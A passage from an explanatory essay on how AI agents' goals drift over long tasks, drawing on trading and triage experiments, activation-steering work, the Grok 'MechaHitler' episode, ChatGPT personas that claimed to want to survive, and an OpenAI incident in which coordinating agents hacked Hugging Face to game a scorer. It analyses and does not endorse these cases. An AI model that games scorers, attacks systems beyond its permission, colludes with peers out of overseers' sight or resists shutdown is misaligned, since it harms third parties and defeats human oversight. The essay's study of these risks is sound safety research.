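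Many of the poor scores after a failed switch came from shares that GPT-4o mini had bought. Most models recognised that profit was now the goal and spent each new budget accordingly, but they didn't sell those shares. Suppose an agent inherits $70 million in low-emission shares and puts $30 million of new money into profitable ones. Its drift score is 0.5 − 0.5 × (30 − 70)/100 = 0.7, although every purchase it made served the right goal. Qwen3-235B did something similar in a run that it had managed from the start. It identified weak low-emission shares in its portfolio as good candidates for sale, then kept them because it had "no explicit sell orders". This looks more like excessive caution than a new goal, but Menon and colleagues count it as drift because the system prompt required the agent to reinvest everything.

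Whether a model puts the system prompt ahead of other explicit instructions is a poor guide to whether a long record of behaviour will make it drift. Menon and colleagues tested this by adding a user message that openly contradicted the system prompt. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B did next best, although it was one of the models most prone to inherit drift. The Gemini models usually obeyed the user, despite having handled the goal reversal well.

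Menon and colleagues also built a simulated emergency room in which the agent sorts the queue of patients. Its assigned goal is to put insured patients first, but it faces pressure, including reports of deaths, to put the sickest first. Most models recovered from an inherited record much better here than in the trading task, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. Each experiment had only five runs, so the differences between models are uncertain.

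### Forgetting, imitation or a change of aim

An agent can stop serving its assigned goal without adopting another. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) distinguishes two ways this can happen. In commitment drift, the goal is missing from the agent's later contexts. In binding drift, the goal and the thing it concerns are both in the context, but the agent loses the link between them.

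The payroll agent could show either kind of drift. If its software trims the context and removes the instruction to use this year's tax rates, the agent may go back to last year's, which is commitment drift. If the instruction is still there but the agent applies it to the wrong country's tax table, that is binding drift. A program that stores the goal and shows it to the agent again at every step can help with commitment drift, but it won't help much with binding drift, because the agent already has the goal and is applying it to the wrong table.

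Arjmandi's experiment supports the distinction only weakly. An agent played interactive puzzle games while ordinary code kept track of its plan. When Arjmandi removed the stored plan, the measured rate of plan abandonment rose from 0 to 1. But the program measured abandonment against a plan that it had worked out in the background and never showed the agent, so the agent could hardly have followed it. The measure was defined in only two of the three runs without the stored plan. Binding errors never appeared, because other code prevented them, and the agent completed no levels in 52 runs.

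Arjmandi treats the trading results as commitment drift, but they don't fit his definition because the assigned goal stayed in the system prompt throughout. An agent might still lose track of a goal that lies tens of thousands of tokens back. Arike and colleagues tested this by replacing the first phase of the task with one long message that repeated a single token, which kept the goal just as far back. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance alone doesn't explain it.

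Arike and colleagues then tested for imitation by keeping the messages the agent had received in the first phase but replacing its responses with meaningless text. If an agent tends to continue whatever pattern it finds in its context, it should now produce more nonsense and trade less. Drift rose with the number of meaningless responses and tended to be higher in the models that had drifted most in the original task. Most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and they call the evidence suggestive. The test also counts a failure to trade as drift, so it shows that a model can copy bad responses in its context, but not that it comes to favour the goal those responses reflect.

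Other results fit imitation better than forgetting. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued Claude 3.5 Sonnet's record than when it continued its own, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet began to buy some of the wrong shares when it continued GPT-4o mini's, although most of these differences were not statistically significant either. In the goal reversal, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning carried on as before even though the new goal was at the top of their context. An agent may also treat its record as evidence of its goal. If it has apparently spent 30 steps buying low-emission shares without anyone objecting, it might infer that the company wants this. However, copying the record without any inference would produce the same trades.

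Models sometimes give reasons for departing from their assigned goal. In a run under pressure to cut emissions, GPT-4o mini noted that one share had the highest expected growth, then chose another, citing criticism the fund had received. The text doesn't establish that these reasons caused the trade, even though it reads like a reasoned change of aim. Experiments on single answers have shown that a model can settle on an action before it writes the justification.

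In the emergency room setting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 held to the insurance rule under pressure with reasoning off, but drifted from it with reasoning on. It may have reasoned that a dying patient matters more than an insured one. If so, deliberation moved it away from its assigned goal and towards values that its developer had probably trained it to have. This is only a guess, because there were just five runs and no analysis of that reasoning has been published.

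An experimenter could apply the test of prediction and correction by stopping the complaining emails, restating the goal and seeing whether the agent returned to it. An agent that had only lost track of the goal or copied its record should recover, but one that had adopted the competing goal would keep working for it. The pressure experiments did not test this, because the messages continued until the end.

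*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to such a test, although what it calls "goal drift" is a milder problem. For example, a search agent might keep looking up the same film after finding the actress it needed, because it is pursuing a subgoal instead of the question it was meant to answer. Shen and colleagues trained a second model to watch the agent and intervene. It intervened less than once per task on average, and the agent's scores on seven question-answering benchmarks rose by 6.66 points. An agent that returns to its task after one intervention probably never gave up its original goal. However, the interventions may also have helped with the task itself, which would raise scores whether or not the agent had drifted.

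The trading experiments most strongly support imitation as an explanation for the drift, along with a reluctance to undo earlier work. Forgetting explains little of the drift when the goal stays in the context. Deliberation's clearest effect was to bring agents back to their assigned goal, but both simulations state that goal in a sentence or two, so an agent that stops to check can find a clear statement of it.

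### Changing a model's mind by talking to it

Conversations can also change a model's positions when it has no assigned goal. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), Geng, Chen and colleagues asked models for their positions, gave them something to discuss or read, and then asked again. They also measured the models' actions with a task in which each choice of tool implied a position. For example, choosing a vegan restaurant implied support for veganism.

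In the debates, two models argued opposite sides of moral dilemmas and of borderline requests that one model would accept and the other would refuse. In the reading condition, a model read political works of up to 80,000 words and answered 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control. The table shows how often the model's position or action changed.

| Model | Stated position, after debate | Action, after debate | Stated position, after reading | Action, after reading |
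|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% |

GPT-5 changed its stated position in 72.7% of cases when another model tried to persuade it with factual information. Reading affected Grok 4 the most, at 27.2%. When models searched the web themselves, their stated positions changed less, by 1.7% to 10.8%, probably because they kept only short excerpts of what they found.

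In conversations of up to ten rounds, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 changed their stated opinions early, but their actions changed more as the conversation went on. A short test that measures only stated opinions could therefore miss part of the effect. The table also shows that stated opinions and actions don't reliably change together. After debates, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its actions much more often than its stated positions. By contrast, the students who came to disapprove of factory farming mostly went on buying meat.

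There are two reasons to discount these percentages somewhat. Models already disagreed on the borderline requests, so the results are weak evidence of how easily a model would give up a firm commitment. Comparing answers before and after also counts ordinary inconsistency as change, and Libert and colleagues found that harmless rewording alone could move a model's verdicts by more than 50 points. But inconsistency can't explain all of the change, because reading tended to move stated positions towards the politics of the text.

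It is less clear that the models were responding to arguments. In a smaller test of only two models and ten questions, Geng and colleagues blanked out the sentences most relevant to each question, up to 200 of them. After reading the full conservative texts, Grok 4 changed its position 90% of the time. With the relevant sentences removed, it still did so 83% to 90% of the time. Geng and colleagues conclude that the general framing of the text matters more than specific information. Yet when Grok 4 read only the relevant sentences, it changed its position 77% to 90% of the time. Either part of the text seems to have been enough to change its position, so the test can't show which one mattered.

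Geng and colleagues measured these changes immediately and didn't test how long they lasted or whether a saved summary would pass them on to later instances.

### Topics that move a model out of character

Developers train a model to play a particular character, usually a helpful assistant, and a long conversation can move it away from that character altogether. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this in the activations of three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its average activations in each. The "assistant axis" is the direction given by

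average activations as the usual assistant − average activations across the other roles

The further a model's activations lie along this direction, the closer the model is to its usual character. Artificially moving the activations the other way made the models more willing to claim to be somebody else. For example, Qwen claimed to come from São Paulo when playing an economist.

Lu and colleagues then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed in character while helping with code and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The messages that moved them furthest from it included emotional confessions, requests to write in a particular voice, demands to describe what it is like to be an AI, and pressure to reflect on their own workings.

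One thing that moves a model out of character is pressure to examine itself, and Herd put much the same pressure on Claude Opus 4.1. In one conversation, a user kept insisting that Qwen was more than a pattern-matcher. Qwen began with careful qualifications but ended by calling the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind", even after the user had mentioned that their family was worried. Lu and colleagues interpret this as flattery of the user's beliefs rather than serious reflection, and the text supports that interpretation.

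The word "drift" may also be misleading. The content of the user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next reply lay on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. The model's position thus depended mainly on what the user had just said, although earlier conversation also shapes what users say. In another example, Qwen played a broker of illegal financial information and answered unethical questions. After the user asked a series of ordinary practical questions, its activations returned to their usual range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs. Such an easy recovery would be less likely if the model had adopted a lasting new motivation.

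Lu and colleagues assigned Qwen different roles and followed each with a harmful request. Qwen complied more often the further the role had moved it from its usual assistant character (the correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52). Its answers also depended on the role itself. The demon and angel roles were about equally far from the assistant, but Qwen gave more harmful answers as the demon.

They also found a way to hold a model in place. Let *h* be the activations at some layer, *v* the assistant axis scaled to length 1, and τ the lowest position on the axis that the researchers allow. Whenever *h* · *v* falls below τ, the software replaces *h* with

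*h* + (τ − *h* · *v*)*v*

The correction moves the activations back to τ along the axis and leaves everything else unchanged. Applied to several layers of Qwen and Llama, it cut harmful answers to role-playing prompts by nearly 60% with no overall loss on four tests of ability. With the correction, Qwen discussed consciousness with the same user without encouraging their delusions. This is better evidence than correlation because the researchers changed the activations directly and the behaviour changed as a result.

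The best-known case of models leaving their usual character comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, which reports its tests of that model. In about 13% of automated behavioural evaluations, models drifted within 50 turns into conversation on spiritual themes, which Anthropic called a "spiritual bliss" state. Lu and colleagues' results offer a possible explanation. When they pushed Llama and Gemma far from the assistant, the models wrote in a mystical, poetic style, and when they pushed pretrained models *towards* the assistant, the models mentioned spiritual or religious purposes less often. Training a helpful assistant may therefore suppress a mystical style that a long conversation can bring back. But Lu and colleagues studied different, smaller models, none of which was using a chain of thought.

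The rate at which conversations end in "spiritual bliss" is evidence that models can converge on an outcome that nobody asked for and that is hard to predict from the purpose of their training. It doesn't show that a model has acquired a spiritual goal. To show that, researchers would need to see the model act on the goal elsewhere, for example by steering an unrelated task towards spiritual subjects.

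### A different goal or just more variation?

Long reasoning might simply make models more erratic. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this idea by giving models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and dividing their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average behaviour is from the correct result, and variance measures how much its behaviour differs between attempts. A model that always chooses the same wrong answer has only bias. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as variance divided by total error.

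They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This could be because harder questions take longer, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. Variance still made up a larger share of the error in the longer attempts, although these were about as accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions the share of their error that came from variance was the same or higher.

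Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI systems are more likely to fail through unpredictable accidents than through steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, many apparent goal changes in long tasks may be noise, and it would be a mistake to look for a new goal behind them.

But length may be a symptom of inconsistency rather than its cause. A model that is unsure about a question may both reason for longer and give different answers each time. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. If reasoning itself made models erratic, incoherence should have risen. Averaging several attempts also reduced variance, but an agent usually can't do that with actions it can't take back.

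The paper drew criticism soon after it appeared. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objected that the paper switches between its technical definition of incoherence and the ordinary meaning of the word, and that its conclusions about future alignment wouldn't follow even if the experiments had found the opposite. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argued that the results are equally consistent with an explanation unrelated to the models tested. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argued that the paper's single measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

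RobertM's first objection matters most for changes of goal, and a simple case shows why. Suppose the payroll agent should report a faulty test, and score each run 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. If it reports the test in a share *p* of runs, its average squared error is 1 − *p*, its squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Incoherence is then

*p*(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*) = *p*

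An agent that reports the test in 90% of runs therefore has an incoherence of 0.9. Its failures in the other 10% might be slips, or it might have decided in each of those runs that its real purpose is to please whoever wrote the tests, and then worked steadily towards that for days. The measure can't distinguish these cases because it compares separate runs and doesn't measure consistency within each one.

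This is a serious gap, because instances that reflect separately on a vague goal, as in Herd's argument, could differ widely from one another even if each one is entirely coherent.

Hägele and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. Bias is defined only relative to a correct result, so they couldn't measure it for open-ended goals. They also believe that training hadn't rewarded the wrong thing in the tasks they chose, and they worry that systematic error would come to dominate in tasks where training had done so. Their results are therefore weakest as evidence about faulty tests and misleading graders, which are the main focus of the behavioral selection model.

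The trading experiments provide some evidence that agents act consistently within a run. In Arike and colleagues' task, drift from the profit goal averaged more than 0.9 over 20 runs for two models, which would be impossible if the errors had gone in random directions. After Menon and colleagues reversed the goal, agents almost always followed either the old goal or the new one completely. A long context can therefore leave an agent working steadily for the wrong outcome, even if it started doing so by copying its own earlier actions.

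## Observations of deployed systems

In the trading experiments, a researcher gave one agent's record to another agent. In everyday use, agents leave text for one another without anyone arranging it, and people copy a model's words from one place to another. In a few documented cases, a model began to talk or act as though it had a new aim, and traces of the change reached other conversations or instances of the model. It takes some work to establish whether a goal changed in any of these cases, whether the model's own reasoning changed it, and whether the change lasted.

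### How a conclusion outlives its instance

If a payroll agent decides that payroll software should serve the people on the payroll, that conclusion will persist after the job ends only if a copy exists outside the agent's context.

An agent may save a conclusion from its deliberation to memory. ChatGPT has had a memory file since at least GPT-4o, its model in early 2025. The model writes most of the entries, sometimes without being asked, and the user can edit or clear them or turn the feature off. Each entry is available only in that user's later conversations. OpenAI later let ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier chats as well. People who probed this feature concluded that it looks up old passages and keeps a written summary of the user, and they found no sign that OpenAI was adjusting the weights for each person. If they are right, clearing the stored text should undo any changes that text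 caused.

Shared files can spread a conclusion from one instance to others. A company's coding agents all read the same code, and if one adds the comment "always round overtime up", the next will probably take it for company policy. That instance can follow the comment without adopting the motive behind it, or even knowing there was one. It may also copy earlier work just because it is there, as some models did when they inherited a record of drifting trades. So the same behaviour in many instances is weak evidence that they share a motivation.

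Text on the public web can reach any AI instance that searches for it, including instances of other companies' models, and nobody can reliably delete it. A developer may also train a later model on the text, and a conclusion in the text can then affect that model's weights.

### Why long-term goals might spread best

Alex Mallen, who helped develop the behavioral selection model, expects AI instances to pass on some motives much more than others. He made this argument in *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, a May 2026 essay for the AI safety group Redwood Research, and at greater length in *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, also for Redwood.

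An instance that wants a particular outcome years from now gains a lot if other instances adopt the same goal, because they will work towards it too. This gives instances with almost any long-term goal a reason to spread it, even if such goals seldom arise. Instances with short-term goals mostly have no such reason. For example, an instance that only wants a high score on its present task gains nothing if another instance wants a high score next week.

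The logic of the behavioral selection model also applies during deployment, but there a motive can gain influence by a different route. It can spread when the behaviour it causes leads other instances to adopt it. This can happen even if the motive never came up in training, and training therefore never favoured it.

Mallen suggests several ways a model that started without a long-term goal could acquire one. The goal could arise by chance, or because someone assigned the model a very ambitious task. A model that has covered up a mistake might need larger and larger cover-ups. Reflection could also lead to a long-term goal. Suppose training produced a reward-seeker, and during deployment it finds convincing evidence that nobody is computing a reward any more. Its goal no longer determines what it should do, so it may start to think about what to pursue instead. Mallen considers the result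 highly unpredictable.

The goal wouldn't have to arise often. If it appeared in one run in 100,000, a developer who tested 1,000 runs would have about a 1% chance of seeing it, while a million runs of real work would produce about ten cases. Testing would be even less likely to reveal the goal if it arose mainly in situations that only real work presents. A schemer that emerges from training has to behave well through all the tests that follow, but when a motive first appears after release, most of those tests are already over. Mallen therefore considers spread during deployment the most plausible near-term route to what he calls consistent adversarial misalignment, in which a model's instances reliably work against its developers.

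He also thought it "still quite unlikely right now", because current models are unreliable, bad at hiding what they do and bad at long-term planning. In the longer essay, he calls it the most plausible of several implausible routes to a catastrophic loss of control, and warns that much of his analysis may be wrong. In the shorter post, he mentions reflection only in a footnote, as a more speculative reason to expect such goals from more capable models.

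An instance with a reason to spread a goal may be unable to, because other instances have to adopt it and their developers trained them to refuse a lot of what they read. A catchy phrase or a useful trick may spread better than any goal, as often happens in human culture. Mallen's partial answer is that an instance with enough access inside an AI company wouldn't need to persuade anyone. It could secretly alter the instructions and memories that other instances read, or interfere with the computers that run them. But he thinks current models lack the stealth and planning this requires.

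### Grok and "MechaHitler"

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on his social network, X. On 8 July 2025, it praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". When users objected, it defended itself with phrases like "truth ain't always comfy", according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

xAI apologised a few days later. In a statement that KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes at length, the company blamed an update to software upstream of the bot, "independent of the underlying language model". For 16 hours, it said, old code had made Grok susceptible to existing posts on X, including extremist ones. xAI said that Grok had mirrored the tone and context of those posts, as Dataconomy's *xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic and violent posts*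 (2025) reports. The company then removed the code.

xAI's account attributes the change in Grok's behaviour to the text it was reading, not to the model's weights. On this account, Grok acquired no new goal and deliberation played no part in the change. Grok's defence of its posts does not necessarily show commitment to them, because a model imitating an angry thread will also defend itself angrily.

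A rival explanation is that xAI had changed Grok's published instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Czopek (2025) judged that Grok's training, including how xAI tells it to respond, and the material it takes in had both probably contributed. xAI was investigating its own product and had a commercial interest in clearing the model itself, and outsiders couldn't rerun the bot with each change undone. But the new instructions were also text in Grok's context, so even if they were the cause, that wouldn't imply a new goal either.

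Later events are more informative about persistence. On 15 July, xAI described two faults in Grok 4 in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. Grok 4 had no surname, so when a user asked for one, it searched the web and sometimes found a viral meme in which it called itself MechaHitler. When a user asked what it thought, it reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, but that it was Grok 4, made by xAI. It then searched for what xAI or Musk had said on the subject.

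The name spread through public text, where instances that had no part in the original posts found it while looking for facts about themselves. Mallen cites this as an example of a chance character trait spreading during deployment, which seems fair for the name. However, a name isn't a motivation, and Grok didn't need to want the name to spread, because people were already sharing the meme. The case shows that a trait can spread between instances through the web, but it isn't evidence that long-term goals spread best.

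Grok's searches for its owner's opinions are a better example of deliberation. Willison thought they suggested "a weird sense of identity" and were probably unintended. Grok reasoned briefly about what it was, which led it to treat "What do you think?" as a question about what its maker thought. xAI tried to correct this reinterpretation of the user's request with new written instructions. According to Tech Edition's *Grok chatbot now barred from referencing Elon Musk or calling itself Hitler* (2025), these told Grok to rely on its own analysis and not on what Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok had said.

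### ChatGPT personas that wanted to survive

By the spring of 2025, users were sharing ChatGPT responses that contained first-person claims of self-awareness and of wanting to survive. Some people called this the "Nova" phenomenon and suspected that ChatGPT's memory made it possible, since the model could store text about itself and read it in the next session.

No reliable figure exists for how often this happened. The accounts come from people who chose to share them, and people rarely share ordinary conversations. If 100 million people use a chatbot and one in 100,000 encounters a persona like this, there will be 1,000 startling transcripts, enough to create the impression of a trend.

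Users also influence these conversations, sometimes without realising it. They choose the subject, show more interest in some answers than others, and decide whether to come back, and the memory file fills up with what they like to talk about. One ChatGPT user, who hadn't known at first that it had a memory, recalled that the model had seemed more human as its memory grew and had appeared to share the user's values and interests. Lu and colleagues found that emotional confessions and pressure to reflect on their own workings moved models away from their usual character, which suggests how a persona might begin. However, they tested other models, without a memory file.

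A persona's stated wish to survive is also easy to explain as role-play. Human writing includes many stories about machines that become conscious and beg their makers not to switch them off, and a model playing this role will make similar pleas. To distinguish role-play from a changed goal, researchers could check whether the model saves notes about itself while helping with an unrelated task, and whether the wish returns after the user clears the memory and asks for something unrelated, such as a recipe. Without such checks, a stated wish to survive is only weak evidence that the model's goals have changed.

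If the reports are accurate, users met the same persona again in later sessions. But a character can persist as a long-running story does, with both the user and the memory file helping to continue it. Users can also paste a persona's words into a new conversation or post them online, and then the text spreads because a person values it, whatever the model's motivation.

### The message board at OpenAI

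In the most thoroughly documented case, from July 2026, OpenAI was giving AI agents hacking exercises from a benchmark called ExploitGym when some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a model used only for internal research, and notes that the models were running with reduced safeguards. This happened during testing, not deployment in the strict sense, but nobody had designed the test as a study of goals.

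OpenAI let three outside researchers read about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought. They describe their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but roughly 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an improvised board. About 700 of those later joined the attack.

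Many of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had exercises that nobody could complete as instructed. They soon worked out how to produce the secret codes that would prove success. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any code obtained by the wrong method. OpenAI didn't use such a check, so the agents could have submitted the codes and passed. Instead, they spent days trying to fool the nonexistent scorer, and hoped that Hugging Face's systems would contain information about it.

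The investigators had an AI model label the reasons for joining that 100 agents gave in the hour when most joined. An agent could give several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
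| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

GPT-5.6 Sol assigned these labels, and METR didn't have time to check them in detail. The model also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the incident, and the investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The smaller counts may therefore be quite wrong. The top result in the table is easier to trust because it fits what the agents spent most of their time doing.

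Most of this looks like a motive the agents already had, combined with a false belief. They wanted to pass, as expected from their training, and they misunderstood how OpenAI would score them. An experimenter could have tested this by telling them that only the code counted and seeing whether they stopped. But the investigators couldn't query the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

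The agents' willingness to help one another is harder to explain in this way. They shared discoveries that did not help with their own exercises, and METR saw no sign of agents using others' work without contributing. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, so that the rest could learn something. One agent with plenty of its budget left hesitated to end its run for such an experiment, but agreed after others urged it on, saying, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

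An agent that gives up its own task to benefit other agents comes close to meeting the test for a new goal, because it sacrifices the old outcome to pursue a different one. But many volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the secret code, so they thought they had little to lose. An OpenAI researcher also told the investigators that the agents' training had included collaborating with other agents in some cases. If that explains the behaviour, the message board revealed a disposition already in the weights. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

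This finding also fits poorly with part of Mallen's account. Mallen expects reward-seekers to be selfish, since each cares only about its own reward, and gives the example of one instance reporting another to get a higher score. In this incident, hundreds of agents cooperated even though their main concern was passing an exercise. Their shared interest in fooling the same scorer partly explains the cooperation, but not the sacrifices. Their aims stayed close to the exercise, however. The investigators found very little reasoning about hiding from people, though an agent with a long-term goal would have had good reason to hide. Cooperation spread widely with no sign of the long-term goals that Mallen expects to spread best.

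### What the agents' reasoning contributed

Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some asked themselves whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One acknowledged that it was exceeding its intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Yong and Bach saw similar reasoning in models that recognised a request was harmful and talked themselves into complying.

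In a few cases, deliberation had the opposite effect. One agent concluded that the activity was malicious and decided to avoid it. Another asked on the message board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. A third, which was deeply involved in the attack, objected that this would be manipulating a real person, and the agent that had asked dropped the idea. METR found only three to six agents that considered telling a human what was going on, and none of them did. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, as if the other agents were in charge.

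It isn't clear how much this reasoning affected what the agents did. They may have decided to join before they wrote down their reasons, and they may have been mostly imitating one another. Of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack took off, more than 90% joined. Agreement this high could mean that copies of the same model found the same argument convincing, or that they tended to do whatever the others were doing.

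The incident provides unusually good evidence about persistence because OpenAI had already deleted an earlier message board on 6 July, when it replaced the shared system that agents had been using to leave messages. It restarted its experiments the next day, and by the evening of 8 July agents had set up two new boards. The agent that started the main one didn't know about the other. OpenAI researchers told METR that these models had been improvising message boards since at least May. Evidently, the combination of model and situation was enough to reproduce the habit without any stored text.

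Other things did depend on text. When the agent that founded the main board was running low on budget, it sent its notes to a newer agent with the same exercise and much more budget. The newer agent took over the research and later directed hundreds of others. After 13 July, a later group of agents found the board and adopted the first group's practice of signing messages to prove who had written them. Wiping the board would probably have ended that practice, at least until another agent reinvented it.

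### Missing comparisons and selective disclosure

Finding out whether the message board caused agents to join the attack would require running the same agents on the same exercises with and without it. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched that week never used the board, but they aren't a fair control group because the agents that found it were usually the ones stuck on impossible exercises. Readers who discussed *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong objected that the investigators apparently couldn't run experiments that removed one factor at a time, and had no permission to ask whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

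Companies also decide what outsiders get to see. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed the list of questions in advance, and could remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators said the report discloses any removals important to their conclusions, and that OpenAI twice invited them back to look at more data. They also admitted worrying that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again. They looked mostly at a single week, and the account of what happened before and after comes from OpenAI, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

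METR has asked AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants these investigations to identify the motives involved and how training and deployment conditions produced them. A full log would help show how often such incidents happen, which is unknown in all three of these cases. To identify causes, companies would also have to keep the models available and rerun the situation with some conditions changed.

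### How developers assess the risk

Some developers publish risk reports, which assess what could go wrong with a model they use themselves or sell to others. In May 2026, Mallen compared several companies' documents and found that only one, Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, discussed misalignment spreading during a particular model's deployment.

Anthropic's main reason for not worrying was that Mythos isn't good enough at making long-term plans and carrying them out unnoticed. It judged that getting around the company's monitoring would take more "carefulness and strategic competence" than Mythos usually displays. Mallen largely agreed and thought most of the analysis was good, but he criticized Anthropic for leaving it out of the report's overall risk assessment, where the company seemed to assume that the model's motivations would not change during deployment. He also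 expected Anthropic's argument to stop holding soon, as models get better at planning and concealment.

The other companies' documents had less on the subject. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 card and xAI's Grok 4.1 card contained no substantial analysis of losing control of the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card also lacked one, though it reported more of the relevant evidence, such as evidence on monitoring. Meta's report on Muse Spark made an overall assessment but left out spread between instances.

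Mallen considered two other arguments a developer might use. The first is that earlier deployments had no such problem, so a slightly more capable model in a similar setting probably won't either. He thought this was reasonable only if the past is representative, but he expects increasing capability to make spread possible. The second is that a model doesn't choose when a bad motive will arise, so some attempts to spread one would be badly timed and developers would catch them. He replied that instances without a good opportunity might not try at all.

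The July incident also suggests that a model's lack of stealth is reassuring only if its developer reads what the model writes. Anthropic's argument about whether a model could avoid notice assumes that someone is watching closely enough to notice. The agents at OpenAI made little effort to hide from people and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, yet Fortune lists among its main findings that OpenAI did not know its agents were hacking Hugging Face. A different company might have caught them sooner.

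Reading every transcript is difficult. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes monitoring in which models summarise transcripts in several stages. The commenter worried that coordination between agents might not be obvious from any single transcript, and that the summarising models might describe other agents' behaviour too favourably, as GPT-5.6 Sol had done for METR.

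Mallen wants developers to treat spread between instances as a separate risk, and to discuss how stable a model's motivations are over a whole deployment. In a longer essay, he recommends limiting how much agents communicate through channels people can't read, continuing to test models after release, and giving them a more stable character. He also describes an experiment to study spread. In the usual test of a company's safeguards, a team plays a hostile model and controls everything it does. In this experiment, the team would control only a small fraction of the model's actions, perhaps chosen at random, and try to cause a failure elsewhere in the system. The result would show how far one instance's bad motive could spread before the safeguards stopped it.

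## What changes of goal mean for predictions made from training

A developer that wants to judge how stable a model's motivations are, as Mallen recommends, has to forecast which motivations training leaves in the model and how likely each of them is to turn into another during deployment. Putting the two together gives

share of motivation B later = sum over every A of (share of A after training × chance that A has become B)

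A motivation's share is the fraction of the model's running instances whose actions mainly follow it. The behavioral selection model describes these shares after training. Anyone who predicts behavior during deployment from those shares alone assumes that almost every instance keeps the motivation it started with, which may well be true for short jobs.

If motivations do change, how well training predicts the result depends on the pattern of change. Reflection might lead different starting points to the same end, so that a reward-seeker and a well-meaning model end up alike. The training record would then be little help in predicting the result, although someone who knew the end point could still predict it. Reflection might instead amplify small differences. For example, the assistant that times traffic lights could have learned either of two rules about harm that earned the same reward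 but led to opposite conclusions about private cars.

Reflection might instead make identical instances diverge, as Herd's argument about vague goals suggests. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes work by Lam and colleagues that treats drift as diffusion, in which each experience gives the agent a small random push. In the simplest kind of diffusion, the typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of pushes, so four times as much experience takes agents about twice as far. Lam and colleagues' simulated agents had diverged significantly after about 1,000 interactions. The survey treats that figure as an order-of-magnitude estimate at best, because the pace depends on how varied an agent's real inputs are.

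An experimenter could tell these patterns apart by taking several slightly different versions of a model and having each one reflect many times.

| What reflection does | Different versions of the model | Repeated runs of one version | Value of a forecast from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes little | stay as far apart as before | agree | good by itself |
| Leads to one end | become alike | agree | poor, unless the end point is known |
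| Amplifies differences | move further apart | agree | good only if someone measures the start very finely |
| Scatters | overlap | disagree | a range of outcomes at most |

### An invented example

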